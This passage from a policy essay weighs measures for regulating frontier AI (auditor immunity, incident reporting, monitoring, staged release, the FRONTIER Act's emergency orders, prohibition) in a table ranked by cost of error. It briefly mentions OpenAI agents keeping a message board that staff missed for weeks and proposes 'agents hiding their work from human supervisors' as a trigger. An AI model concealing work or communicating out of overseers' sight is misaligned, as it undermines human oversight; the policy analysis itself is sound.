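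However, auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. This immunity removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, though its supporters usually argue that no firm would otherwise risk bankruptcy over a disaster at another company. It would be safer for developers to pay a fee to the government, which would then assign the auditors. Only a handful of firms may be qualified, but even if the government had just two to choose from, an auditor couldn't lose a client by being strict.

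### Ranking measures by how well they survive a mistake

A government can make a mistake by acting on a false warning or by responding too weakly to a true one. The table starts with the measures that do the least damage if the warning is false.

| Measure | If the warning is false | If the warning is true and nothing stronger is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Wasted staff time | Officials learn of the danger, but only after something has gone wrong |
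| Monitoring | Higher costs, some loss of confidentiality | Officials may see signs before serious harm |
| Outside audit | Perhaps weeks of delay | It catches poor safeguards but may miss unfamiliar dangers |
| Staged release | Months without the product for some people | It limits harm by users, but not by models still inside the company |
| Conditional limits | Little, if the condition is never met | It works if somebody independent spots the danger in time |
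| Prohibition | Large forgone benefits for as long as it lasts | It works if everyone obeys |

Incident reporting comes first because it is cheap, easy to repeal and useful even if the original fear was wrong. How well it works depends on who receives the reports. Pilots are reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA through a system the FAA funds, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A similar system for engineers at AI companies would be worth trying, alongside the compulsory reports from the companies.

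Monitoring costs more because somebody has to watch continuously, but it can catch trouble that a company hasn't recognised as an incident. OpenAI's staff missed the meaning of their agents' message board for weeks. An outside monitor might not have done better, but without a test to finish, it would have had less reason to let the message board continue.

Staged release did little harm in one case where the alarm proved false. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because people might use it for disinformation. It released progressively larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But staged release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

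A conditional limit is a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A mistaken order would therefore end by itself, unlike the saccharin labels.

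If the danger is real, the word "imminent" is the bill's weak point, because an official who has to wait until a catastrophe is close may not see it coming. The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds by another route, so nobody could easily compensate if the condition were too narrow. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying earlier triggers, such as agents hiding their work from human supervisors while the normal safeguards are on.

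Where a prohibition ranks in the table depends on how much it covers. A narrow one, such as forbidding chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, belongs near the top. A worldwide ban on superintelligence comes last because of the benefits people might lose, but if the warning is true, it may be the only measure in the table that would be enough. Someone who thinks the danger is both likely and irreversible can therefore reasonably start from the bottom of the table.

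Other people have good reason to start with the first measures and add later ones as evidence accumulates. That works only if the early measures don't rule out the later ones. An incident-reporting law by itself is a precaution that imposes little burden, but if it also permanently overrode state laws, it could block stronger state measures, as the federal cigarette-labeling law did.
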